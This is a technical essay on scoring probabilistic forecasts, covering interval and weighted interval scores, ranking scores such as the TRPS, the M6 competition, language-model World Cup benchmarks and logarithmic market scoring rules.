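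But whole-distribution scores are somewhat more complex, and many users found their results odd for forecasts with two peaks. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50 percent chance each to a company selling 0 or 10 aircraft, and it sells none. Her CRPS is 2.5. Someone who was certain it would sell 2 gets a CRPS of 2, which is better because lower scores are better, although he had ruled out the actual result. Metaculus hoped the survey would settle the matter, but opinion was fairly evenly split, and it kept the local score.

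That is a modest case for the log score, based mostly on simplicity and the lack of a clear demand for change. Metaculus gives a stronger reason elsewhere in the essay. Log scores are more sensitive than Brier scores to probabilities below 10 percent and above 90 percent, and forecasting consequential tail events is one of Metaculus's main goals. The same reasoning applies to numerical questions. The essay leaves out another advantage, that differences in log score don't depend on units, so a site can average them over questions about dollars, dates and deaths.

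### Percentiles and intervals

Many organisers ask for a few percentiles instead of a full curve. If a forecaster states q as her percentile at level τ (0.9 for the 90th percentile) and the outcome is y, her quantile loss, also called pinball loss, is

τ · (y − q) if the outcome is above q, and (1 − τ) · (q − y) if it is below.

For the 90th percentile, this is the nine-to-one penalty from the first section. Each percentile has its own loss, so the organiser can ask for any number of them. A single percentile gives little information about the rest of the forecast.

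The CRPS is twice the average quantile loss over all levels from 0 to 1. At a threshold x above the outcome, the Brier score is (1 − F(x))², which equals the integral of 2(1 − τ) over the levels τ from F(x) to 1. These are the levels whose percentile lies above x. When the thresholds are added up, each level τ whose percentile is above the outcome therefore contributes 2(1 − τ) times the distance between the two, which is twice its quantile loss. Thresholds below the outcome work the same way, with F(x)² and 2τ. In the shipping example, every percentile up to the 50th is 10 weeks and has no loss. The higher ones are 20 weeks, and their losses fall from 5 to 0 as the level rises. The average over all levels is 1.25, so the CRPS is 2.5.

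An interval forecast is a pair of percentiles. If the interval runs from l to u and leaves a probability of α outside, split equally between the two ends, the interval score is

(u − l) + (2/α) · (the distance by which the outcome missed the interval)

The distance is zero if the outcome fell inside the interval. For an 80 percent interval, α is 0.2, so the penalty is the width plus 10 times the distance. A's 80 percent interval ran from 0.36 to 1.64, so her penalty is 1.28 for the width plus 3.59 for the miss, or 4.87. B's interval contained the outcome, but his penalty is 8.97 because of its width.

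Judging intervals by coverage and width separately can mislead. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a series in which some values were much easier to predict than others, and used it to compare three methods of making 95 percent intervals, with 100,000 forecasts per method.

| Method | Coverage | Average width | Interval score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True percentiles for each forecast | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
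| The same interval every time | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Narrowest on average for 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

All three methods had the right coverage, and the third had the narrowest intervals. But it achieved this by shrinking its interval to a single point whenever the next value was hardest to predict, which is when a user most needs a wide interval. The interval score revealed this flaw because the misses were large.

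The interval score is the same for every outcome inside the interval, so it doesn't distinguish outcomes near the centre from those near the edges. The formula also assumes that the ends are particular percentiles, the 10th and the 90th for an 80 percent interval. If an organiser asks only for "an interval that is 80 percent likely to contain the answer", forecasters can honestly give a different one, such as the shortest interval that meets this description, which the score then penalises.

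The weighted interval score (WIS) combines several intervals with the median m. With K intervals it is

WIS = 1/(K + ½) · (½ |y − m| + the sum of (α/2) · interval score over all K intervals)

The weight α/2 cancels the 2/α in the penalty, so each unit of distance outside an interval adds 1 to that interval's weighted score, whatever its level. The formula equals the average of twice the quantile loss over all the percentiles the forecaster stated, and it approximates the CRPS when there are many percentiles.

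The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths from many research teams, made the weighted interval score (WIS) prominent. Earlier influenza contests had asked for probabilities over fixed ranges, but Bracher and colleagues explain that sensible ranges couldn't be chosen for a new disease whose numbers varied so much between places and weeks. The hub instead asked for 23 percentiles, which give a median and eleven intervals. The log score doesn't work with this format, because an outcome beyond the outermost percentiles could have almost any density. Those percentiles form a 98 percent interval, so even a perfectly calibrated team forecasting some fifty states and territories would have about one such outcome a week. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of disease forecasts based on wastewater, calls the WIS the de facto standard in epidemiology.

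The table shows how the forecasts of A and B compare.

| Score for an outcome of 0 | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Log score (higher is better) | −2.23 | −2.17 |
| CRPS (lower is better) | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Absolute error of the median (lower is better) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Interval score, 20 percent interval (lower is better) | 2.44 | 1.77 |
| Interval score, 80 percent interval (lower is better) | 4.87 | 8.97 |
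| WIS with the hub's 23 percentiles (lower is better) | 0.64 | 0.75 |

B scores better on the median and on narrow intervals near the centre, and A scores better on wide intervals. If an organiser scores only one interval, the choice of interval therefore determines the winner. Each forecast's WIS is slightly lower than its CRPS, mainly because four of the hub's 23 percentiles lie at the extreme ends, where both forecasts had small losses.

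The WIS also splits into parts for the width of the intervals, outcomes above them and outcomes below them. Of A's 0.64, 0.11 comes from width and 0.53 from forecasting too high, while B's 0.75 all comes from width. Bracher and colleagues use the split to compare two models that forecast influenza one week ahead in the 2016/2017 season. The models' intervals were about equally wide, but one model had an average WIS of 0.25 percentage points and the other 0.35, because outcomes fell outside the second model's intervals more often or by a larger margin.

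### Large quantities and small ones

The CRPS and the WIS are in the same units as the answer, so an average over several questions depends mostly on those with the largest numbers. If one region has 10,000 cases of a disease, another has 100, and a model's forecasts are 20 percent too high for both, the errors are 2,000 and 20, and the small region contributes about 1 percent of the total. This happens even with perfect forecasts. If the true distribution is a bell curve and the forecaster reports it exactly, the expected CRPS is about 0.56 times the standard deviation, and larger quantities usually have larger standard deviations.

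Bosse and colleagues propose taking the logarithm of both the forecast and the outcome before calculating the score. The error in each region is then ln 1.2, or 0.18. For moderate errors, a difference in logarithms is close to a percentage error, but it treats forecasts that are too high or too low by the same factor equally. If the outcome is 100, forecasts of 50 and 200 have absolute errors of 50 and 100, but both have an error of 0.69 on the log scale. Epidemics tend to grow exponentially, so the log-scale error of an epidemic forecast also measures how wrong it was about the growth rate.

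To test the effect, they rescored forecasts that seven models had submitted to the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub for 32 countries between March 2021 and December 2022. The ordinary scale penalized models most for missing the peak of a wave and predicting further growth while cases were already falling. The log scale gave more weight to failing to predict an upswing while numbers were still low. The models' ranking on a single forecast hardly changed between scales, but their ranking by average score changed considerably. The hub's combination of all the forecasts ranked first on both scales.

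The choice of scale depends on which errors matter most. Bracher and colleagues defended the ordinary scale, arguing that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should be penalized more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. In the later paper, Bracher and his co-authors argue that log-scale scores should accompany ordinary-scale scores, not replace them. Using both seems right for epidemics, where large outbreaks do the most harm but early warning is valuable. The case for the log scale is stronger for a benchmark that mixes share prices with protest counts, because the size of the numbers has nothing to do with their importance.

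A transformation keeps the score proper if the organiser chooses it before anyone knows the outcome, because it only changes which quantity is forecast. The forecaster in effect forecasts the logarithm of the number of cases instead of the number itself, and her honest distribution for the number determines her honest distribution for the logarithm. Percentiles are easy to convert, since the 90th percentile of the logarithm is the logarithm of the 90th percentile. The organiser may also divide the forecasts and the outcome by the last value known when the forecasts were made.

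Dividing by the eventual outcome is not safe, because it gives errors more weight when the outcome is small. A forecaster can then do better by shading her forecast downwards, as the pessimist did under percentage error. Taking the logarithm of the finished CRPS also fails, because it gives an enormous reward to scores near zero, which encourages gambling on a very sharp forecast. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues where the true spread was 1, reporting a spread of 0.9 scored best under this rule.

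Zero has no logarithm, so Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every forecast and outcome before taking logarithms. The amount added affects the results. When they added only 0.001, the smallest countries got the largest weight in the average.

Even a legitimate transformation can change which forecaster scores best. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) warns that two forecasters of wind speed may swap places under the CRPS if the organiser converts their forecasts into wind power, even though their beliefs are the same. Their order doesn't change under the log score.

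### Extreme outcomes

Organisers often care most about extremes, such as record heat. If they score only the days on which a record occurred, a forecaster who predicts a record every day isn't penalised for her false alarms. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. As Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, her best report under squared error is then the temperature she would expect if a record were certain, however unlikely one is.

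A refinement removes the part of each forecast below the threshold, rescales the rest so that it adds up to 1, and applies the CRPS to the result. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather* (2022) points out that this score ignores the forecast probability of an extreme event. Two forecasters who give a 1 percent and a 90 percent chance of exceeding the threshold get the same score if their curves have the same shape above it.

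The threshold-weighted CRPS solves the problem by selecting thresholds instead of days. For a cut-off t, it is

∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx, taken only over values of x above t

The score stays proper because every day still counts and each remaining threshold still has its own Brier score. It isn't strictly proper, because the forecaster can rearrange her probability below t without changing her score. Suppose the organiser of the inflation question cares only about rises of more than 2 points. The outcome was 0, so no such rise occurred. B had given one a 28 percent chance and gets a penalty of 0.098, while A had given it 2 percent and gets a penalty of less than 0.001.

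The choice of score affects how AI weather models compare with physics-based ones. Biegert and colleagues compared three AI models with the European weather centre's physics-based model on record heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model tended to do best when they scored only the records that occurred, but the AI models generally did better under threshold-weighted scores. The AI models forecast records too rarely and were penalised mostly for misses, while the physics-based model forecast them more often and was penalised mostly for false alarms. The models differed mainly in calibration, rather than in how well they could tell risky days from safe ones.

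No proper score can reliably check the far tail of a forecast. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that, for any distribution, there is another with an almost identical expected score whose tail behaves completely differently. An organiser can test whether forecasters give sensible probabilities to a flood of a stated height, but can't tell from an average score whether they are right about floods far beyond anything in the data.

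### Forecasting several numbers together

Some questions concern several numbers at once, such as next year's interest rates in two countries. Scoring each number separately can't show whether the forecaster understands how they move together. The energy score extends the distance formula to this case:

energy score = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

Here X, X′ and y are lists of numbers, and the double bars stand for the straight-line distance between two lists. When each list has only one number, the score is the CRPS. The score is strictly proper, and it stays so if the organiser raises all the distances to the same power between 0 and 2.

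The energy score's weakness is that it penalizes errors about correlation only slightly. Suppose each of two interest rates will end at either 4 or 5 percent, with equal probability, and the two end at the same level three times out of four. A forecaster who knows this has an expected energy score of 0.408. One who treats the rates as independent has an expected score of 0.427, which is less than 5 percent worse. The variogram score, which compares the forecast and actual differences between each pair of numbers, is more sensitive to correlation, but it is not strictly proper.

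## Scoring forecasts of a ranking

A ranking question has far more possible answers than a question about a match or an interest rate. Three items can finish in 6 different orders, ten in 3,628,800, and the twenty clubs of the Premier League in about 2.4 quintillion. Organisers could in principle treat each order as one option in a multiple-choice question and apply the usual scores, but nobody can state that many probabilities. Organisers therefore ask for a shorter report, which leaves out part of what the forecaster believes.

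| Report | Numbers needed for ten items | Suitable score | Belief the score elicits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probability for every order | 3,628,800 | Log score | The whole distribution over orders |
| Rank-probability matrix | 100 | Tournament rank probability score | Each item's chance of finishing in each place |
| Pairwise probabilities | 45 | Brier score on each pair | The chance that one item finishes above another |
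| Top-three list with probabilities | 10 | Brier score on each item | Each item's chance of finishing in the top three |
| One best-guess order | One order | Kendall distance or rank correlation | A "typical" order, which depends on the score |

### A probability for every order

If a forecaster gives a probability to every possible order, an organiser can use the log score, and she expects the best score when she reports the probabilities she believes. Her score equals the sum of her log scores on who finishes first, who finishes second given who came first, and so on. The organiser can therefore ask these questions one at a time without changing the total.

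The Plackett-Luce model replaces the long list of probabilities with one positive number for each item, called its strength. It fills the places from the top, and the chance that an item takes the next place is its strength divided by the total strength of the items not yet placed. Suppose A, B and C have strengths of 5, 3 and 2. A finishes first with probability 5/10, and B then takes second place with probability 3/5, so the order ABC has a probability of 0.3 and a log score of −1.20. The order CBA has a probability of 2/10 × 3/8, or 0.075, and a log score of −2.59. A finishes above B with probability 5/(5 + 3), however strong C is.

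The Mallows model starts from a central order, which the forecaster considers most likely, and a number between 0 and 1. The central order has a relative weight of 1, and any other order's weight is multiplied by that number once for each pair of items it reverses. If the central order is ABC and the number is 0.5, the weights are 1 for ABC, 0.5 for ACB and BAC, 0.25 for BCA and CAB, and 0.125 for CBA. Dividing by their total gives ABC a 38 percent chance and CBA 5 percent. Because the Mallows model has only one number for uncertainty, it can't describe a race with a near-certain winner and an open contest for second place. The Plackett-Luce model can, if one strength is much larger than the rest.

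A bot could instead simulate a football season thousands of times and report how often each order came up. The log score works badly with such a report because even ten thousand simulated seasons cover almost none of the possible league tables. The real table will almost certainly be missing from the sample, and the bot will score minus infinity.

### The rank-probability matrix

Simulations are much better at estimating a rank-probability matrix than the probability of each complete ranking, because each team finishes in each place often enough to estimate how likely that is. *Evaluating one-shot tournament predictions* (Ekstrøm, Ley and colleagues, 2019) proposes the tournament rank probability score (TRPS) for these matrices. The TRPS is the ranked probability score (RPS) of a team's finishing place, averaged over all teams and all boundaries between places. Lower is better, and a forecaster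 gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually gives each team of finishing in each place.

In one of their examples, a forecaster thinks that teams 1 and 2 will take the first two places and teams 3 and 4 the last two. Within each pair, she gives the expected order a 75 percent chance. If all four teams finish as expected, her TRPS is 0.021. If both pairs finish in reverse order, it is 0.188. A flat forecast, which gives every team a 25 percent chance of every place, gets 0.208 in both cases. If the organiser instead averages the log score over the teams, the two forecasts tie when both pairs are reversed, because each gave every team a 25 percent chance of the place it took. Credit for near misses is easier to defend for a ranking than for a single match, since a team that comes second instead of first has done almost as well as predicted.

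The TRPS also works when a tournament doesn't produce a complete ranking. The 2018 World Cup had 32 teams but only seven distinguishable results: first, second, third, fourth, and elimination in the quarter-finals, round of 16 or group stage. Grouping places makes forecasting easier, so a flat forecast scores 0.120 for that World Cup, compared with about 0.17 for a large league with a full table. Scores from different tournaments are therefore not comparable.

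Ekstrøm and colleagues scored five forecasts of the 2018 tournament. The best, based on a bookmaker's odds, had a TRPS of 0.086. Two versions of a machine-learning model got 0.089 and 0.090, and a forecast based on Elo ratings, which measure teams' strength from past results, got 0.101. The flat forecast came last. Under the contest's original rule, a weighted log score, the first version of the machine-learning model narrowly beat the bookmaker-based forecast (0.365 against 0.367, lower is better). The bookmaker-based forecast had given high probabilities to Germany, Brazil and Spain, which all did badly.

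That weighted log score shows why the organiser should check a matrix's totals. It gave a weight of 1 to the teams that finished first and second, and smaller weights to lower places, down to 1/16 for teams that went out in the group stage. If the organiser scored each team separately, a forecaster who gave a team equal chances of winning the tournament and of going out in the group stage would get the best expected score by claiming a 94 percent chance of winning. The rule is proper only if the probabilities for each place add up to the number of teams that will take it, because each place is then a separate question, such as "which team will finish first?", with a fixed weight. The weighted version of the TRPS doesn't have this problem, because its weights apply to the boundaries between places and don't depend on where a team finishes.

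A single tournament, particularly a knockout, is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Ekstrøm and colleagues simulated 10,000 tournaments of each type, calculating match probabilities from team strengths as in the Plackett-Luce model. In the most evenly matched knockouts with eight teams, a forecaster who knew the true strengths beat the flat forecast only 85 percent of the time. In a league of 16 teams that all played each other twice, she almost always did. The simulations also included an overconfident forecaster, who knew which teams were stronger but reported that order as certain. In evenly matched knockouts with 16 teams, his average score was 0.188, worse than both the flat forecast's 0.15 and the 0.111 of the forecaster who knew the strengths.

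### Two beliefs with the same matrix

A proper score for the matrix gives the forecaster a reason to report it honestly, but the matrix doesn't contain everything she believes about the ranking. Suppose three items are being ranked. Clara gives a one-third chance to each of the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, and Dan gives a one-third chance to each of ACB, BAC and CBA. Both think every item has a one-third chance of finishing in every place, so they submit identical matrices and get identical scores, even though each thinks all of the other's orders are impossible.

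| Event | Clara | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| A finishes above B | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B finishes above C | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| C finishes above A | 2/3 | 1/3 |

At even odds, a bettor who trusts Clara should bet that A will finish above B, and one who trusts Dan should bet against it. The organiser can distinguish the two forecasters by asking for pairwise probabilities and averaging the Brier scores. If Clara is right, the expected score is 0.222 for her, 0.333 for Dan and 0.25 for someone who says 50 percent for every pair. The log score on whole orders separates Clara and Dan more sharply, giving her −1.10 and him minus infinity.

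Clara's belief is circular, since she expects A to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A. The Plackett-Luce model can't express this, because in that model the stronger of two items always has the better chance of finishing above the other. Her best approximation gives all three items equal strengths, which lowers her expected log score from −1.10 to −1.79. The Mallows model is hardly better, at −1.78. Beliefs as circular as Clara's are rare, but a matrix always leaves out which items tend to rise and fall together.

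Pairwise probabilities, in turn, can miss differences that the matrix shows. If a forecaster is sure that the order will be either ABC or CBA and considers them equally likely, she gives 50 percent to every pair. So does someone who considers all six orders equally likely, although only the first forecaster is sure that B will finish second. Together, the matrix and the pairwise probabilities determine the probability of every order of three items, but not of four, because the probabilities of 24 orders require 23 independent numbers and the two reports supply at most 15.

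Pairwise answers can also contradict each other. Whatever the final ranking, one or two of the three events in the table above will happen, so their probabilities must add up to between 1 and 2. A bot that answers each question separately might give each event an 80 percent chance, for an impossible total of 2.4.

A bot that simulates whole rankings doesn't need to work out the pairwise probabilities first. The Kendall distance between two rankings is the number of pairs that they put in opposite orders. Replacing the ordinary distance with the Kendall distance in the distance formula for the CRPS gives exactly the sum of the Brier scores over all pairs. Using its square root instead gives a form of the energy score, which is strictly proper for the whole distribution over orders and never gives minus infinity. But this score probably still has low sensitivity to errors about how the items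 move together.

### Lists and best guesses

Many organisers only want to know which items will finish near the top. A forecaster can then state each item's chance of finishing in the top k, and the organiser can apply the Brier score to each item. This is the TRPS with all the weight on one boundary. The probabilities should add up to k, since exactly k items will be in the top k.

If forecasters submit only names, the best list depends on how the organiser awards points. Suppose two of five teams will reach a final. A forecaster gives A and B a 40 percent chance of being the finalists, C and D 30 percent, and C and E 30 percent. C is the most likely finalist, at 60 percent, followed by A and B at 40 percent each. With one point per correct name, she does best by listing C and either A or B, and expects one point. But if she scores only when both names are correct, she does best by listing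 A and B, the most likely pair. By her own forecast, listing C with A or B would have no chance of scoring.

Sometimes the organiser asks for a full ranking but later learns only which items made the top group. The organiser can then score the forecast by counting the pairs in which an item that missed the top group was ranked above one that made it. *Reliable Multi-label Classification* (2019) notes that the forecaster minimises the expected count by sorting the items by their probability of making the top group.

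When the outcome is a complete order and forecasters submit only one best guess, the usual scores are the Kendall distance, Kendall's tau and Spearman's rank correlation. *Preference rules for label ranking* (2019) defines Kendall's tau as the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Spearman's rank correlation is based on the squared differences between predicted and actual places. A forecaster's best answer can depend on which score is used, even if her beliefs stay the same. Suppose she gives ABC a 45 percent chance, BCA 40 percent and CBA 15 percent. The table shows what she can expect from three possible answers.

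| Answer | Chance of being exactly right | Expected Kendall distance (lower is better) | Expected Spearman correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 45% | 1.25 | 0.10 |
| BCA | 40% | 1.05 | 0.25 |
| BAC | 0% | 1.15 | 0.35 |

The best ranking to report depends on the score. Under the Kendall distance, it is what *Ranking Median Regression* (2017) calls a median ranking, an order with the smallest expected distance from the real one. Under Spearman's correlation, it is the items sorted by their average place. Here that produces BAC, an order the forecaster considers impossible, just as the mean of a two-peaked forecast can be a number that will never occur. As with single-number forecasts, the organiser should announce the score in advance.

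A best-guess order also doesn't show how confident the forecaster is. A forecaster who is certain of ABC and one who slightly prefers it submit the same answer. Both measures treat all places alike, so swapping the first two clubs in a league table counts the same as swapping the last two. The label-ranking paper describes weighted versions of the correlations that give more weight to the top places.

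### The M6 competition

*The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes a large-scale test of probabilistic rank forecasts in real financial markets. The organisers picked 50 American stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like a single share. The contest had twelve rounds of four weeks each, from March 2022 to early 2023. In each round, teams gave each asset five probabilities, one for each fifth of the ranking by returns. Each forecast therefore had 500 numbers, instead of the 10,000 in a full matrix with a probability for every asset at every rank.

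The organisers divided each RPS by five, the number of categories, and averaged the results over all assets and rounds. Their baseline was a forecast of 20 percent for every fifth and every asset, which always averages 0.16. *Quasi-average predictions and regression to the trend* (2024), a paper by an entrant, points out that a forecaster who picked a fifth at random and claimed to be certain would average 0.32.

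Of the 163 teams that entered at the start, 38 beat the baseline over the whole contest and only 3 beat it in all twelve rounds. The median score was 0.162 and the mean 0.179, so a typical team would have done better by submitting 20 percent everywhere. The winner scored 0.1565, about 2.2 percent better than the baseline, and the eighth-placed team scored 0.1573.

A team could beat the baseline without predicting which assets would do well. Another entrant's paper, *An adaptive volatility method for probabilistic forecasting* (2023), explains that a team could do this at low risk by using how often each class of asset had landed in each fifth between 2015 and 2020. Calm assets usually land in the middle and volatile ones at the extremes. Suppose a calm fund has chances of 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 percent of landing in the five fifths. The baseline has an expected RPS of 0.128, and a forecaster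 who forecasts these chances has 0.120, even though she can't tell whether the fund will do better or worse than average.

Even the successful teams were overconfident. Makridakis and colleagues pooled the forecasts of the 38 teams that beat the baseline and found that events given a probability above 30 percent happened less often than forecast, by a margin that grew with the probability. Events given very low probabilities happened more often than forecast.

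When a team in the contest didn't send a new forecast, the organisers reused its last one. In the final round, only 28 percent of the teams sent a new one. All five winners of the overall forecasting prizes updated their forecasts every time, but across all teams the number of updates had little relation to performance.

Teams also submitted investment portfolios, and the quality of their forecasts was almost unrelated to the performance of their portfolios. The correlation was 0.04 among the 138 teams whose forecasts differed from the baseline. Many teams may not have used their forecasts to invest. Investors also need to know which assets move together, because a portfolio's risk depends on that. As with Clara and Dan, separate probabilities for each asset don't show this.

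### How AI benchmarks simplify rankings

Tests of language models usually replace a ranking with a few easier questions. In a spring 2026 tournament for bots, Metaculus asked where March 2026 would rank among the warmest Marches on record, according to the American weather agency NOAA. The options were warmest, second or third, fourth to tenth, and outside the top ten, and the answer was second or third. The bots were forecasting one column of a rank-probability matrix, the column for March 2026, with places grouped together. Because Metaculus uses a log score, they got no credit for probability they put on neighboring options.

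The 2026 men's football World Cup was well suited to scoring forecasts of whole rankings, since 48 teams played in twelve groups of four before the knockout rounds. At least five research teams tested language models on it, but none asked for a full rank-probability matrix or for probabilities of complete orders. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) asked only about individual matches. *WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) had six models name the group winners, semifinalists, finalists and champion, and gave points for correct names. Every model got ten or eleven of the twelve group winners right, so that question hardly separated them.

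*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a probabilistic ranking. Seven models answered under four conditions, with or without web search and with two versions of the prompt, giving 28 forecasts per question. Before the tournament, the models gave each of the 48 teams' chances of winning its group and of reaching the semifinals, and also named their picks. They named the correct group winner 91.1 percent of the time, but all 28 forecasts picked Portugal in a group that Colombia won. Ten forecasts named all four semifinalists, and the average forecast named 3.29 of them.

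The semifinal probabilities should have added up to four, but in several forecasts they didn't. Schröder and colleagues left them uncorrected and measured the squared error for each team. Where the total was above four, subtracting the same amount from each team's probability, as described earlier for questions with several options, would also have reduced the error here.

Only two of the projects scored complete group tables, and both used single best guesses. *WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a separate project despite the similar name, used Kendall's tau to compare the tables of 13 systems with the real ones. The systems scored between 83.3 and 88.9 out of 100. These scores match the percentage of pairs in the right order, and correspond to 60 to 64 of the 72 pairs of teams that shared a group. Random tables would average 36 correct pairs, so the systems did much better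 than chance, but only four pairs separated the best from the worst.

In that test, a program calculated each system's table from its predicted match scores, which may not give the order the system would consider most likely. For example, a team with a 40 percent chance of winning each of its three matches, and smaller chances of a draw and of a loss, might get three predicted wins and the maximum nine points. If the matches are independent, the chance of three wins is only about 6 percent.

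Shianifar and Faiud (2026), in *AI World Cup 2026*, asked ten AI assistants directly for the order of each group. An assistant got 5 points for the right group winner, 5 for the right top two in either order, 3 for each team it correctly predicted to advance, and 2 for each team in the right place. The assistants earned between 221 and 264 of a possible 312 points. These points hardly affected the final leaderboard because knockout scores varied much more, from 0 to 242. Two assistants got no knockout points, although the rules gave 2 points for every team correctly placed in the round of 32, so their knockout predictions were probably missing or unreadable rather than just wrong.

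Organisers could get a rank-probability matrix from forecasts they already collect. Schröder and colleagues have each model's pre-tournament probabilities for all 72 group matches, along with its expected number of goals for each team. These could be used to simulate every group thousands of times, count how often each team finished in each place, and calculate the TRPS. But the simulation would have to account for the dependence between a team's matches. A team that is better than forecast in its first match will probably be better than forecast in the next two as well, so treating the matches as independent would produce an overconfident matrix.

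## How combinatorial market makers price very large sets of outcomes

Nobody can state a probability for every possible Premier League table, but many people could each give an opinion on a small part of the question. Prediction markets collect such opinions by letting traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a forecast of about 60 percent.

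Related contracts should have related prices, but in ordinary betting they often don't. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a racetrack, where a bet on a horse to win doesn't change the odds that it will finish in the top two. In a combinatorial market, every price comes from a single probability distribution over all possible outcomes, so a bet on one event also moves the prices of related events.

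With thousands of possible bets, a trader rarely finds someone who wants to take the other side of her bet. The organiser can solve this with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price for every bet and changes its prices after each trade. The best-known one is the economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR).

### How the LMSR sets prices

Suppose there are n possible outcomes, of which exactly one will happen. For each outcome ω, the program keeps a count q(ω) of the shares it has sold. Each share pays $1 if ω happens and nothing otherwise. From these counts the program calculates a cost function:

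C(q) = b · ln(the sum of e^(q(ω)/b) over all outcomes)

A trader whose purchase changes the counts from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The price of a very small purchase of outcome ω is

p(ω) = e^(q(ω)/b) / (the sum of e^(q/b) over all outcomes)

These prices are always positive and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution. To bet on an event such as "A finishes first", a trader buys one share of every outcome in which it happens, and the price of the event is the sum of those outcomes' prices. The price rises as she buys, so a large purchase costs more per share than a small one.

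The liquidity parameter b controls how fast prices move. In the table, a trader buys 100 shares of an event priced at one third, in a market with six equally likely outcomes. The last column gives the most the organiser can lose.

| b | Cost of 100 shares | Price afterwards | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $89.0 | above 0.999 | $17.9 |
| 100 | $45.3 | 0.576 | $179.2 |
| 1,000 | $34.5 | 0.356 | $1,791.8 |

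When b is small, one modest trade can push a price almost to certainty. Raising b lets the market absorb bigger trades, but the organiser risks more money.

### Why traders earn the improvement in the log score

Taking the logarithm of the price formula and multiplying by b gives b · ln p(ω) = q(ω) − C(q). Now suppose a trader changes the counts from q to q′, which changes the prices from p to p′, and outcome ω happens. She receives q′(ω) − q(ω) dollars and has paid C(q′) − C(q). Her profit is therefore

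[q′(ω) − C(q′)] − [q(ω) − C(q)] = b · ln p′(ω) − b · ln p(ω)

A trader's profit is b times the log score of the prices she leaves behind, minus b times the log score of the prices she found. She can't change the prices she found, so, as with an ordinary log score, she expects the most profit from moving the prices to the probabilities she believes. This assumes that she cares only about expected profit, has enough money and trades once. A trader who plans to return could gain by hiding her information at first. Chen and colleagues note that if the traders' private information is independent once the outcome is known, honest trading is still an equilibrium, meaning that no trader gains by departing from it while the others are honest.

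The organiser's maximum loss follows from the same formula. In the sum of all the traders' profits, each trader's starting prices cancel the previous trader's final prices, which leaves

b · ln(final price of ω) − b · ln(starting price of ω)

The final price is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0. If all n outcomes start at a price of 1/n, the traders together can't earn more than b · ln n, however much they trade.

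This limit on the market maker's loss grows slowly with the number of outcomes. With b = 100, it is $179 for the six possible orders of three items, $1,510 for the orders of ten items and $4,234 for the orders of the twenty Premier League clubs. A market maker running twenty separate markets, one for each place in the table, could lose up to $5,991, and the prices in those markets could be inconsistent with each other.

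### A market on three items

Suppose A, B and C can finish in any of six orders, b is 100, and every order starts at a price of one sixth. Eva buys 100 shares of "A finishes first", which covers the orders ABC and ACB. Dudík, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Log-time Prediction Markets for Interval Securities*, give a shortcut for the cost of s shares of an event priced at P:

cost = b · ln(1 − P + P · e^(s/b))

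With P = 1/3 and s = 100, this is 100 · ln(1.573), or $45.28. ABC and ACB now cost 0.288 each, and the other four orders cost 0.106 each. Felix then buys 100 shares of "B beats C" for $62.01.

| Event | Starting price | After Eva's purchase | After Felix's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finishes first | 0.333 | 0.576 | 0.576 |
| B finishes first | 0.333 | 0.212 | 0.310 |
| A beats B | 0.500 | 0.682 | 0.633 |
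| B beats C | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.731 |

Eva's purchase raised the price of "A beats B", because A beats B whenever A finishes first. It left "B beats C" at one half, because A finishing first gives no information about the order of B and C. Felix's purchase lowered "A beats B" a little, because B beating C is some evidence that B will do well in general. Neither trader had to work out how their purchase would affect the other prices.

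If A finishes first, Eva receives $100 and makes a profit of $54.72, which equals 100 · ln(0.288/0.167). If the final order is ABC, the organiser owes the two traders $200 and has collected $107.29, so he loses $92.71. If it is CBA, he owes nothing and keeps the full $107.29.

### Why exact prices are out of reach

The program adds up six terms after every trade when there are three items, but it would have to add up 2.4 quintillion for the Premier League. Chen and colleagues proved that there is probably no fast way to compute this sum, even if the organiser limits traders to very simple bets.

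Their result concerns a class of counting problems called #P. One example is counting the ways to colour a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match, rather than just deciding whether it can be done. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem in #P. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

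Chen and colleagues showed that pricing is #P-hard by using the market to solve a counting problem already known to be hard. The problem is to count the orders of n items that satisfy k conditions, such as "A above B" and "C above D". For each condition, a trader buys b · ln(n!) shares of the matching bet, where n! is the number of possible orders. Each purchase multiplies by n! the weight e^(q/b) of every order that meets the condition.

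An order that meets all k conditions therefore has weight (n!)^k, and any other order has at most (n!)^(k−1). If at least one order meets all the conditions, there are fewer than n! others, so their combined weight is less than (n!)^k. Dividing the total weight by (n!)^k and rounding down therefore gives the number of orders that meet every condition. For example, with three items and the single condition "A above B", three orders have weight 6 and three have weight 1. The total is 21, and 21/6 = 3.5 rounds down to 3. The total weight is e^(C/b), so a program that could calculate the cost function C quickly could also count these orders quickly.

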